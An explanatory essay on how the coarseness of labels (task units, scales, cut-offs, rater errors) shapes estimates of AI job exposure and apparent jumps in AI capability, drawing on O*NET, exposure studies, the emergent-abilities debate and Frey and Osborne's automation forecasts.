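# How the Coarseness of Labels Shapes Forecasts of AI Capability and Job Exposure

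## What exposure labels are and how they become forecasts

Exposure labels are judgments about which pieces of work artificial intelligence (AI) could do or speed up. Researchers collect them for hundreds of occupations, turn them into numbers, and use the numbers to estimate how many workers AI might affect. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi note in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) that the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on such estimates. The labels differ a good deal in how finely they divide the work. One rater may mark a whole occupation as automatable or not, while another grades a single finished piece of work on a nine-point scale. This fineness is called labeling granularity, and it covers the unit being rated, the number of steps on the scale, and the number and kind of raters.

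### From one task to millions of workers

Most American studies take their lists of occupations and the tasks within them from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. The current release contains 18,838 task statements.

A typical entry is O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, which has 28 tasks. These include checking figures and postings for errors, banking cash and checks, answering questions about accounts, preparing purchase orders, and operating calculators, typewriters and copy machines. The last of these has an importance score of 87 out of 100.

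O*NET's *Task Statements* defines a task as "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67 percent and its mean importance rating is at least 3, and as "supplemental" otherwise. Preparing payroll has an importance score of 93 but is supplemental, so its relevance rating must be below 67 percent. The ratings come from people who do the jobs and from occupational experts, and according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) they now cover 912 occupations.

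Economists break jobs into tasks because a technology can transform some parts of a job and leave others unchanged. Mouchel and colleagues trace this task-based view to a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and complement them in non-routine ones. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes the main alternative, which is to model the whole economy as one function that combines capital and labor. Such a model does not distinguish between occupations, so it is little help for predicting which jobs will change.

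The best-known task labels come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They call a task exposed if a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if the saving would need extra software or image tools, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is then a weighted average:

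occupation score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is a task's score, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose bookkeeping consisted of only five tasks. The tasks below are real, but the scores and time shares are invented.

| Task | Type | Score | Share of time | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check figures and documents for errors | core | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Receive, record and bank cash and checks | core | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
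| Answer questions from computerized accounts | core | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Compile financial reports and tables | supplemental | 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Prepare purchase orders and expense reports | supplemental | 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 0.475 |

The next step is to choose a cut-off, the value above which an occupation counts as exposed. Mouchel and colleagues use 0.5. The bookkeepers score 0.475, so they just miss being counted. If there were a million of them, the headline count of exposed workers would be a million lower than if they had scored above the cut-off.

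The score depends heavily on how tasks are weighted. Mouchel and colleagues weight them by estimated share of working time, derived from workers' answers about each task's relevance and frequency. Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, which makes the same five scores average exactly 0.50. With equal weights they average 0.60, which puts the million bookkeepers back in the count. The score also depends on the credit given to tasks that need extra software. Reducing that credit from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the time-weighted score to 0.34, and giving full credit raises it to 0.75.

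The last step is to add up employment in every occupation above the cut-off. Using labels from seven language models, Mouchel and colleagues estimate 30.1 million American workers, or 23.0 percent of those in the employment statistics. The 2023 scores give 36.2 million. Both figures use employment data from May 2021 and include everyone in an occupation above the cut-off, even a clerk who spends all day handling cash.

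The same scores can produce quite different headlines depending on the cut-off. Eloundou and colleagues reported that about 80 percent of US workers could have at least 10 percent of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected.

### Exposure, capability, adoption and job loss

None of these numbers is a forecast of job loss, although people often read them that way. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between technology that helps workers and technology that displaces them, and they do not predict when anyone will adopt it. Capability is narrower than exposure and means what an AI system can do when somebody tests it. The 2023 raters judged from descriptions of the work, without running such tests. Adoption is what people use AI for on the job. Automation of a task goes further, because the AI does the task and the worker no longer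 does.

One task shows how far apart these can be. Authorizing drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies received the top score of 1 in the 2023 data. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reported that it had never observed Claude doing this task, even though it agreed that a language model could in theory speed it up. It listed legal constraints, software requirements and human checks among the reasons why use can lag. (Its data cover only Claude, so a specialized pharmacy product could be doing the work unseen.)

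If such a product took over every refill, a clinic might or might not need fewer medical assistants. Virginia Career VIEW's *Medical Assistants* lists refills among the occupation's core tasks, along with collecting blood, giving medications and preparing patients for the physician, and someone would still have to do those other tasks.

People also use AI for some tasks that score 0 for exposure. All seven models that Mouchel and colleagues used gave a 0 to a statistical assistant's task of interviewing people and keeping track of their answers, but people do use Claude for it. This can happen because a person may find AI useful for a task without finishing it in half the time.

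The same gaps appear across whole groups of occupations. Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, and that Claude covered 33 percent in practice. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but it did find tentative signs of slower hiring among those aged 22 to 25. Its method could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

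Automating many of an occupation's tasks need not shrink it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that higher productivity lowers prices, and if customers respond by buying much more, employment can grow. New tasks can also appear. Anthropic cites an earlier exercise of the same type, which found that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth. The labels may have correctly identified which work could move abroad, but they were a poor predictor of which jobs would disappear.

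### The unit, the scale and the raters

The unit, meaning the thing that gets a label, can be a whole occupation, a task, or part of a task. The estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerization used labels for whole occupations. A single label for an occupation covers people whose work differs. According to O*NET, 21 percent of surveyed bookkeeping clerks said their job was highly automated, and 35 percent said it was not at all automated.

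Eloundou and colleagues had the same problem at a lower level. Their human raters mostly labeled 2,087 general work activities, while OpenAI's language model GPT-4 labeled all 19,265 occupation-specific tasks. One activity, executing sales or other financial transactions, belongs both to casino cashiers, who cash checks in person, and to online merchants, who send e-mail confirmations. A single label for it is likely to be wrong for some workers. The human raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to.

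Some parts of a task are easier to automate than others, so Mouchel and colleagues had each model split a task into two to five subtasks and base the final label on the subtask that takes up most of the worker's time. But finer units do not fix the method if jobs are more than the sum of their tasks. Eloundou and colleagues concede that a task list may leave out tacit skills, and that some tasks depend on others coming first. They write that if the breakdown misrepresents how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

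The simplest exposure label is binary. The 2023 scheme has three values, and a nine-point grade or a percentage is finer still. The halving rule illustrates what a coarse scale loses. If AI saves 45 percent of the time on one task, 55 percent on another and 95 percent on a third, the first counts as unexposed and the other two get the same label. Eloundou and colleagues call their threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it because annotators could interpret it easily, which is a real advantage. A percentage scale would separate all three tasks, but only if raters can tell 45 percent from 55, and those who can't will add noise.

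Raters can be experts, workers in the occupation or language models. In the study by Eloundou and colleagues, the human raters were the researchers themselves and annotators experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models. They knew the technology well but knew little about many of the occupations, and the researchers acknowledge that good labels would need people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

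The number of raters also changes the scale. One rater choosing among 0, 0.5 and 1 can produce only three scores, but the average of seven such raters can take fifteen values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one fourteenth. The extra values are informative insofar as the raters disagree for good reasons, such as a task being borderline. If seven models all make the same mistake, averaging their scores won't correct it.

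### Ranking and level

A set of scores can get the ranking right (which tasks or jobs score higher than others) but the level wrong (how high the scores are in absolute terms). If every score in the bookkeeping table were half as large, the five tasks would keep their order, but the occupation's score would drop from 0.475 to about 0.24. A union needs the ranking to decide which members to retrain first, while a count of workers with scores above 0.5 depends on the level.

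The usual statistics for checking scores mostly measure ranking. Correlation runs from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation is 1 when two measures fall on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman correlation is the same calculation done on ranks, so it ignores the spacing between scores. Halving every score changes neither correlation.

The third statistic, AUC (area under the curve), applies when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether people use AI for a task. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has 0.5.

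Suppose clerks use AI for compiling reports (score 1) and answering questions about accounts (0.5), but not for the other three tasks. That makes six pairs of a used and an unused task. Reports score higher than checking and cash, and tie with purchase orders. Questions score higher than cash, tie with checking, and score lower than purchase orders. Counting each tie as half, the total is 4 out of 6, an AUC of 0.67. A finer scale that broke the two ties would raise the AUC to 0.83 if it ranked both pairs correctly, and lower it to 0.50 if it ranked both incorrectly.

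Mouchel and colleagues built four versions of their scores. The seven models rated each task either from its description alone or with added context, which consisted of news and research passages, survey facts about the workplace, and instructions to reason by subtask. The researchers then either averaged the seven ratings equally or calibrated them by weighting the models so that the combined score tracked observed use of Claude. In the table below, the correlations are with observed Claude use across 756 occupations, and the AUC measures how well the scores separate tasks with such use from tasks without it.

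| Scores | Workers above 0.5 (millions) | Spearman | Pearson | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | 36.2 | 0.701 | 0.640 | 0.766 |
| No context, equal weights | 69.0 | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.813 |
| No context, calibrated | 49.9 | 0.688 | 0.635 | 0.821 |
| Context, equal weights | 39.0 | 0.700 | 0.662 | 0.797 |
| Context, calibrated | 30.1 | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.791 |

The Spearman correlations in the table are nearly the same in every row, while the number of exposed workers ranges from 30 million to 69 million. Someone who checked only whether the scores put occupations in the right order would have no reason to prefer the lowest count to the highest. The Pearson correlations are slightly higher for the versions with context, because their spacing between occupations is closer to the spacing in observed use.

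Part of the AUC advantage over the 2023 scores comes from the finer scale of Mouchel and colleagues' scores. The 2023 scores take only three values, so many tasks tie. When Mouchel and colleagues rounded their own scores to the same three values, the AUCs fell to between 0.748 and 0.788, statistically indistinguishable from the 2023 scores' 0.766. The comparison also favors the 2023 scores, because the measure of Claude use excludes any task with a 2023 score of 0.

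Calibrating the seven models to observed use could not correct the level of their estimates. Observed use averaged 0.067 on the zero-to-one scale, while the most conservative model averaged 0.205, and a weighted average of the models cannot fall below the lowest one. Even a perfect match to 0.067 would not have shown how many workers are exposed, because people may not yet use AI for a task it could help them do in half the time, or may use a product other than Claude.

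## How coarse or noisy labels can make or hide jumps

Where a cut-off is set can change the count of exposed workers at a given moment by millions, and it can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. Progress can look like a crashing wave, in which AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding on a narrow group of tasks, or a rising tide, in which its success rates improve gradually across most tasks at once. Cut-offs, all-or-nothing scoring, scales that run out at the top and mistakes by raters can each make one pattern look like the other. They can also produce a plateau, a period when the score changes little.

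### Cut-offs

Suppose a task counts as automatable if AI succeeds at it more than half the time, and a better model raises the success rate on every task by 0.1. If the rates started out evenly spread from 0 to 1, the share of automatable tasks rises from 50 to 60 percent. If they all started between 0.42 and 0.48, the share jumps from 0 to 100 percent, and further gains can't raise it.

| Gain on every task | Share above 0.5 (rates start between 0 and 1) | Share above 0.5 (rates start between 0.42 and 0.48) |
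|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 52% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 70% | 100% |

The last column shows a flat stretch, a jump and a plateau, although the tasks in both columns improved equally. The columns differ in how many tasks sit just below the cut-off. In the bunched case, once the best task reaches 0.5, each further gain of 0.01 moves another 17 percent of the tasks across it. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who also produced the 47 percent estimate, started from yes-or-no labels too when they forecast that computerization would come in two waves.

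*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) proves a general version of the point. If a score rises toward 1 in steps as small as you like, say 0.001, and the only reported result is whether it has reached 0.5, that result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score goes from 0.499 to 0.500. If the reported result were a continuous function of the score, such as its square, small enough steps would always produce small changes.

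A jump in a yes-or-no result is therefore weak evidence that the underlying ability jumped. It isn't evidence against a real jump either, since a leap in ability from 0.1 to 0.9 would look the same. Alpay and Alakkad do not say that every jump on a test is artificial. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, suggests that a claimed jump is more convincing if it survives changes to the scoring rule, test items and prompt.

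### All-or-nothing scoring

Some work is useful only if every part of it is right. If a task has ten steps, and AI gets each one right with probability s regardless of how the others went, it completes the whole task with probability s¹⁰. Per-step reliability of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 then gives whole-task success of 0.11, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. Raising per-step reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 percentage points to whole-task success, while the slightly smaller improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 56.

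When a task counts only if every step is right, early progress barely shows in the score. A model that gets each step right half the time completes about one ten-step task in a thousand. On a test of 100 such tasks, it would score zero about nine times out of ten and look no better than a model that can't do any of the steps.

Alpay and Alakkad also work out how long the delay lasts. Suppose the failure rate on a single step shrinks in proportion to 1/Nᵅ, where N is the size of the model. For a task with k steps to fail as rarely as a single step did before, each step has to fail about k times less often, which takes a model about k^(1/α) times as large. With ten steps, the model must be ten times as large if α is 1, and 100 times as large if α is 0.5. They found the same pattern when they tested a group of current language models on answers with several fields. Scores for getting every field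 right stayed near zero until one model scored much higher, while scores with partial credit rose smoothly.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they usually aren't. If all of a model's mistakes fell in the same attempts, a per-step reliability of 0.80 would mean finishing 80 percent of the tasks instead of 11 percent. An AI system that notices and fixes its own errors would also finish more tasks than the formula predicts. So s¹⁰ usefully illustrates why long tasks can seem to become possible suddenly, but I wouldn't use it to predict when they will.

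### Scales that run out

Under the halving rule of Eloundou and colleagues, no task can score higher than 1. If a language model alone cuts a one-hour task to 25 minutes and the next model cuts it to five, a worker goes from 2.4 tasks an hour to 12, but the task scores 1 both times. Once every task in an occupation scores 1, the occupation's score can't rise.

Fixing this requires a higher top class on the scale or harder tasks for the raters. Adding steps in the middle wouldn't help.

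*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) has a possible example of a scale hiding improvement. The study scored Qwen3.5 language models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on nine aspects of behavior. The score for safety calibration barely rose with size. The researchers suspect that training in refusing requests had already put the smallest model near the top of the scale. With only three models, it is also possible that the larger ones were not much better at safety calibration.

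Percentages have a milder version of the same problem. An improvement from 97 to 99 percent correct removes two-thirds of the errors, though it looks small.

### Log-odds and raters' mistakes

Statisticians often deal with this by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A rate of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a rate of 0.95 has 2.9, and a rate of 0.05 has −2.9. The scale has no upper or lower limit. Going from 0.97 to 0.99 adds about 1.1, as does going from 0.50 to 0.75.

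Solving the formula for p gives the logistic curve, where z stands for the log-odds:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The curve is S-shaped, so a steady rise in z hardly changes p when p is near 0 or 1, and changes it fastest around 0.5. Researchers fit this curve to yes-or-no outcomes by assuming that z changes linearly with another variable, such as task length.

The success–duration curve relates AI's success rate on a task to the time the task takes a person. If the curve is steep, AI succeeds at nearly all tasks up to a certain length and fails at nearly all tasks that are much longer. As AI improves, tasks near that length flip from failure to success, so progress looks like a crashing wave. If the curve is shallow, success rates are similar for short and long tasks, and progress raises them together, like a rising tide. Researchers have used workers' grades of AI output to study which is happening.

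Graders make mistakes, and mistakes flatten the curve. Suppose they wrongly accept 20 percent of bad outputs and wrongly reject 10 percent of good ones. The success rate they record is

recorded rate = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

If AI succeeds on 95 percent of short tasks and 5 percent of long ones, the graders record 86.5 and 23.5 percent. The true gap in log-odds is 5.9, but the recorded gap is 3.0. A researcher who fitted a logistic curve to these grades would find about half the true steepness, and could easily mistake a sharp drop in success on longer tasks for a gradual one.

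With error rates like these, the recorded gap cannot exceed 3.6. Graders would record that gap if AI succeeded on every short task and failed on every long one, giving recorded success rates of 90 and 20 percent. The same errors cap the recorded rate at 90 percent, however good AI becomes.

Using several raters helps if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of three independent raters with these error rates would raise the recorded gap to 4.3. Researchers can also correct for the errors by calculating p = (recorded rate − 0.2) / 0.7. To do this, they first need to measure the error rates on a sample of outputs whose quality is known by another method.

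If the graders' error rates stay constant, they can't create a jump, because the recorded success rate is then a straight-line function of the true one. But apparent progress can come from a change in those error rates. For example, if the graders became more lenient and accepted 30 percent of bad outputs instead of 20, the recorded success rate on long tasks would rise from 23.5 to 33 percent with no change in the AI.

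Averaging can hide jumps even if nobody makes a mistake. If AI went from always failing to always succeeding at one more of 20 tasks each month, the average success rate would rise by five points a month, which would look like smooth progress. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern within language models, which learn particular things abruptly during training but at different times, so the average error falls smoothly. The jumps reappear when the researchers split the average into its parts.

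### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued over these effects most in the case of "emergent abilities". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply.

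Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. They accepted that giving credit only for an exact answer could hide gradual gains, and for six of the tasks they found that the models' probabilities for the right answer improved while the scores stayed flat. But they called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

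Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of scoring method explains many apparent jumps in ability. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for exact answers, performance on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens (the chunks of text that models produce) were wrong, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models had some accuracy on the exact-answer measure.

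Schaeffer and colleagues looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which give no partial credit. This would be less striking if most of the tests used those rules anyway. Most directly, they created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a cut-off, certain cut-offs made an ability seem to appear suddenly. This shows that scoring can create jumps, but not that it created all the reported ones, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

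The choice of scoring can determine whether accuracy on three-digit addition appears to accelerate as models grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracy of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. Accuracy therefore rises by 6 points per doubling of size over the first interval and 19 over the second. If we treat each answer as three digits that the model gets right independently, the implied accuracy per digit is 22, 43 and 93 percent, and the gain per doubling falls from 19 points to 13 instead of accelerating.

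In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replied that people often want an exact answer. The answer to 15 + 23 should be 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues make a similar complaint about counting wrong tokens. If a model gives the sum of 4237 and 5487 as 2724 instead of 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

These replies are about which score to care about, but other researchers have looked for jumps that remain under continuous scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed three models through training and tested them on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Accuracy stayed at about 25 percent, the level of guessing, until the models' average error in predicting text fell to about 2.2. The probability that the models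 gave to the correct option, which is a continuous score, also began to improve at that point. Performance then climbed gradually, so this was a bend rather than a jump, but a forecaster looking only at the flat part would still have missed it.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer sums than they had trained on. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle the longer sums and those that hadn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump when a run landed in the upper cluster. The two clusters remained when they used a continuous score, so a cut-off can't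 have created them.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar jumps within single training runs of Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training. On a task of repeating a pattern, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. Putting the later copy's attention patterns (which earlier words the model draws on) into the earlier copy recovered most of the ability. This is good evidence of real jumps, but only on narrow tasks and in models with at most 410 million parameters.

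A 2025 study by Sun and Wang, described by Berti and colleagues, compared 1,186 public models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any test. Averaging across many models could have hidden jumps in individual models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not others.

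I think people who forecast AI's effects on work shouldn't infer a sudden change in AI from a yes-or-no score alone, or assume that a smooth average rules out sudden changes on particular tasks.

### When a cut-off is the right measure

Wei's argument about 15 + 23 applies to firms too. A firm either accepts a piece of work or doesn't, and an invoice that is 90 percent correct may still have to go back. The share of outputs above a cut-off may then be what matters economically, and a jump in that share would be a real economic event even if the underlying ability improved smoothly.

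The right cut-off is hard to know. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, checking AI's attempt takes 10 minutes, and the person starts from scratch if the attempt fails. If p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, the expected time is 10 + 60(1 − p) minutes. AI saves time if p is above 0.17 and halves the time if p is at least 0.67. If checking takes 25 minutes instead, the cut-offs become 0.42 and 0.92. A cut-off of 0.5 picked for convenience may not match the decision of a firm with either checking time.

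Firms with different costs will also switch at different times. If their cut-offs for a task were evenly spread between 0.3 and 0.9, a rise in AI's success rate from 0.45 to 0.55 would increase the share of firms using AI for that task from 25 to 42 percent. The total would rise gradually even though each firm switched all at once. A jump in the total requires many firms to have similar cut-offs, or many tasks to have similar success rates.

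Even if everyone uses the same cut-off, a finer score makes it easier to see a jump coming. If the tasks with success rates between 0.42 and 0.48 improve by 0.02 a year, someone who knows the rates can predict that the tasks will start reaching 0.5 in one year and that all of them will have reached it in four. With only yes-or-no labels, these tasks would all be marked zero until the first one reached 0.5, giving no warning of the jump.

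Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous scores for forecasting for much the same reason, though they say they know of no studies on whether human judgment uses cut-offs. Wei agreed that a smooth score would be very valuable if it predicted exact-match results, but had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could make such predictions.

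## Yes-or-no labels for whole occupations

The forecast of two waves comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated how many American jobs computers and robots could take over. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, trained a statistical model on those labels, and used it to score all 702 occupations for which they had data. Those occupations covered 138 million jobs in 2010.

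### Seventy hand labels

Frey and Osborne labelled occupations with a group of machine learning researchers. They read the O*NET task list and job description for each occupation and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks, assuming plenty of data were available. An occupation got a 1 if they judged every task automatable, allowing for some simplification of the work, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

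Under this rule, a job in which machines could do 19 of 20 tasks gets the same label as a job in which they could do none. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) found that 37 of the 70 labels were 1s, more than one would expect under this rule. They doubt that all 37 occupations meet it. The 37 include accountants and auditors, whose O*NET description includes interpreting records to give advice and whose tasks include interviewing staff.

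Coelli and Borland also object to the assumption about data, because collecting information is part of many jobs. Of the 13 non-routine thinking occupations that got a 1, 12 are rated average or higher for the importance and level of gathering information. The 2013 paper does not explain how the group settled on a label when its members disagreed.

### From 70 labels to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne then described every occupation with nine O*NET variables. These stand for what they considered the three main obstacles to automation.

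| Obstacle | O*NET variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, working in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

Most of the variables rate the level of an ability that a job needs. For manual dexterity, O*NET's examples range from screwing in a light bulb to packing oranges as quickly as possible to performing open-heart surgery. Coelli and Borland point out that O*NET offers 246 such characteristics, and that Frey and Osborne gave no detailed reason for choosing these nine.

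A Gaussian process classifier links the variables to the labels. It gives each occupation a hidden number and assumes that occupations with similar values on the nine variables have similar hidden numbers. Fitting the model to the 70 labels raises the hidden numbers of occupations labelled 1 and lowers those of occupations labelled 0. For an unlabelled occupation, the model estimates the hidden number mainly from the labelled occupations that most resemble it, and a logistic curve converts that number into a probability. If an occupation resembles none of the labelled ones, its probability stays near 0.5.

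To check the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. They did this 100 times. The average AUC was 0.894, which means the model ranked an occupation labelled 1 above one labelled 0 about nine times in ten. A simpler version, equivalent to logistic regression, had an average AUC of 0.827.

The model's strong test performance is good evidence that the labels follow the nine variables consistently, but it doesn't show whether the labels are right. If the researchers had wrongly marked every kind of clerk as automatable, the model would have learned the mistake and still done well on the test.

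The model's score for an occupation can also contradict its label, because Frey and Osborne treated the labels as noisy measurements. *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) gives the example of waiters, whom the experts had labelled not automatable but the model scored as automatable. It says the 2016 opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, proved the model right. One chain shows that some restaurants can operate without waiters, but not that machines can do everything waiters do elsewhere.

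Finally, Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability was above 0.7 and low risk if it was below 0.3. These cut-offs put 47 percent of US employment, or about 65 million jobs, in the high-risk group, 19 percent in the medium group and 33 percent in the low group.

### The two waves and the plateau

A chart of employment against these probabilities has a hump near each end and a dip in the middle. Frey and Osborne write that the probability axis "can be seen as a rough timeline". On that reading, the chart shows two waves of computerization separated by a "technological plateau".

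In the first wave, computers and robots replace most workers in transportation, logistics, office support and production, along with many in services, sales and construction. Automation then slows while engineers gradually improve robots' perception and dexterity, which allows robots to take over medium-risk work such as installation, maintenance and repair. The second wave cannot begin until machines acquire creative and social intelligence, and it would affect managers, teachers, health professionals, scientists and engineers.

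Frey and Osborne treat the axis as showing the order in which jobs could be automated, with only a rough timeframe. They expect machines could take over high-risk jobs "perhaps over the next decade or two", but do not predict how many years each obstacle will take to overcome. They also leave out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect timing. In 2018 they wrote that the study "said nothing about the pace" of automation. That is a fair description of the calculation, but the passage about waves and a plateau makes sense only as a claim about pace.

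Their explanation of the plateau doesn't fit their own data very well either. They attribute it to perception and manipulation, because medium-risk occupations have relatively high ratings on those variables. Here are some of the averages they report:

| Variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
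| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |

High-risk jobs need slightly more dexterity on average than medium-risk jobs, though they should need less if dexterity were what held back automation of the medium-risk jobs. Of the physical variables, only cramped work space is higher in the medium group, and it varies a great deal within each group. These averages aren't conclusive, because the classifier can use combinations of variables. But the low-risk group differs most clearly from the other two, and it does so on originality and social perceptiveness.

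### What the probability measures

The classifier's output is its confidence that an occupation belongs with those marked 1, not the share of the occupation's tasks that machines can do. If machines could clearly do 95 percent of an occupation's tasks and clearly couldn't do the rest, an accurate classifier would score the occupation near 0.

The scores also don't show when an occupation will be automated. The labelling question was about state-of-the-art equipment, so the labels contain no information about which occupations would come next. Reading the scores as a timeline requires assuming that the less an occupation resembles the automatable ones, the longer it will take to automate. That is plausible, but the calculation doesn't test it.

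A score in the middle is especially hard to read as a date. It can mean that an occupation resembles some that were labelled 1 and others that were labelled 0, or that it is unlike all 70, in which case the classifier has little relevant data and falls back towards 0.5. Some of the jobs on the "plateau" may be there for the second reason rather than because of slow technical progress.

Labelling only the clear cases also tends to push scores to the extremes. Suppose that occupations are spread evenly on a scale of difficulty from 0 (easy to automate) to 100 (very hard). The labellers feel confident only about those below 30, which they mark 1, and those above 70, which they mark 0. If the fitted logistic curve gives a probability of 0.95 at a difficulty of 30 and 0.05 at 70, it falls from 0.7 to 0.3 between difficulties of about 44 and 56, so only about 12% of occupations get scores in that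 range.

In this invented example, the difficulty of automating occupations rises evenly, yet 44 percent of them are high risk, 44 percent are low risk and only 12 percent are in between. Someone who read the probabilities as a timeline would expect two waves of automation with a lull between them. An occupation with a difficulty of 10 scores 0.997 and one with a difficulty of 40 scores 0.81, so both are in the "first wave". Occupations with difficulties of 40 and 70 are just as far apart but fall in different waves.

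So this kind of design can produce two humps even if jobs don't fall into two kinds, though jobs might really have been divided that way in 2013. Osborne and Frey agree that the two humps are "the result of the confidence of our model", but they think the confidence is justified because the model predicted most held-out labels correctly. However, the held-out occupations came from the same 70 clear cases, so accuracy on them can't show how well the model handles occupations that the experts found too hard to label, which are the ones that would fill the dip between the humps.

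There is some evidence that the division is real. A German study by Dengler and Matthes used a different method, measuring the share of routine tasks in each occupation. It also found two humps, though less pronounced ones, according to *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016). Even so, a division between more and less routine jobs would not predict when machines will take over either kind.

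### Yes-or-no and graded labels from the same experts

In *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Stephany and Lorenz (2021) asked 35 experts about Austria's 100 most common professions. Of these, 21 worked on machine learning and AI, and 14 represented companies in fields such as construction, insurance and retail. They answered yes or no to whether algorithms or mobile robots would take over each profession's characteristic tasks "to a significant degree within the next 10 years".

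Stephany and Lorenz turned the experts' answers into two kinds of label. A profession got a yes-or-no label only if at least 75 percent of the experts agreed on it, which left 29 professions labeled 0 and 16 labeled 1. They also gave each profession a graded label, the share of experts who said yes, which let them keep the contested professions too.

| Profession | Share saying yes | Yes-or-no label | Graded label |
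|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 93% | 1 | 0.93 |
| General office clerks | 75% | 1 | 0.75 |
| Accountants | 63% | none | 0.63 |
| Software developers | 36% | none | 0.36 |
| Waiters | 18% | 0 | 0.18 |
| Childcare workers | 3% | 0 | 0.03 |

They then matched the labels to PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which workers report how often they do things like writing reports, using spreadsheets or advising people. They fitted models that predict a profession's label from workers' tasks, education, skills and employers, and used the models to estimate a probability for each Austrian worker.

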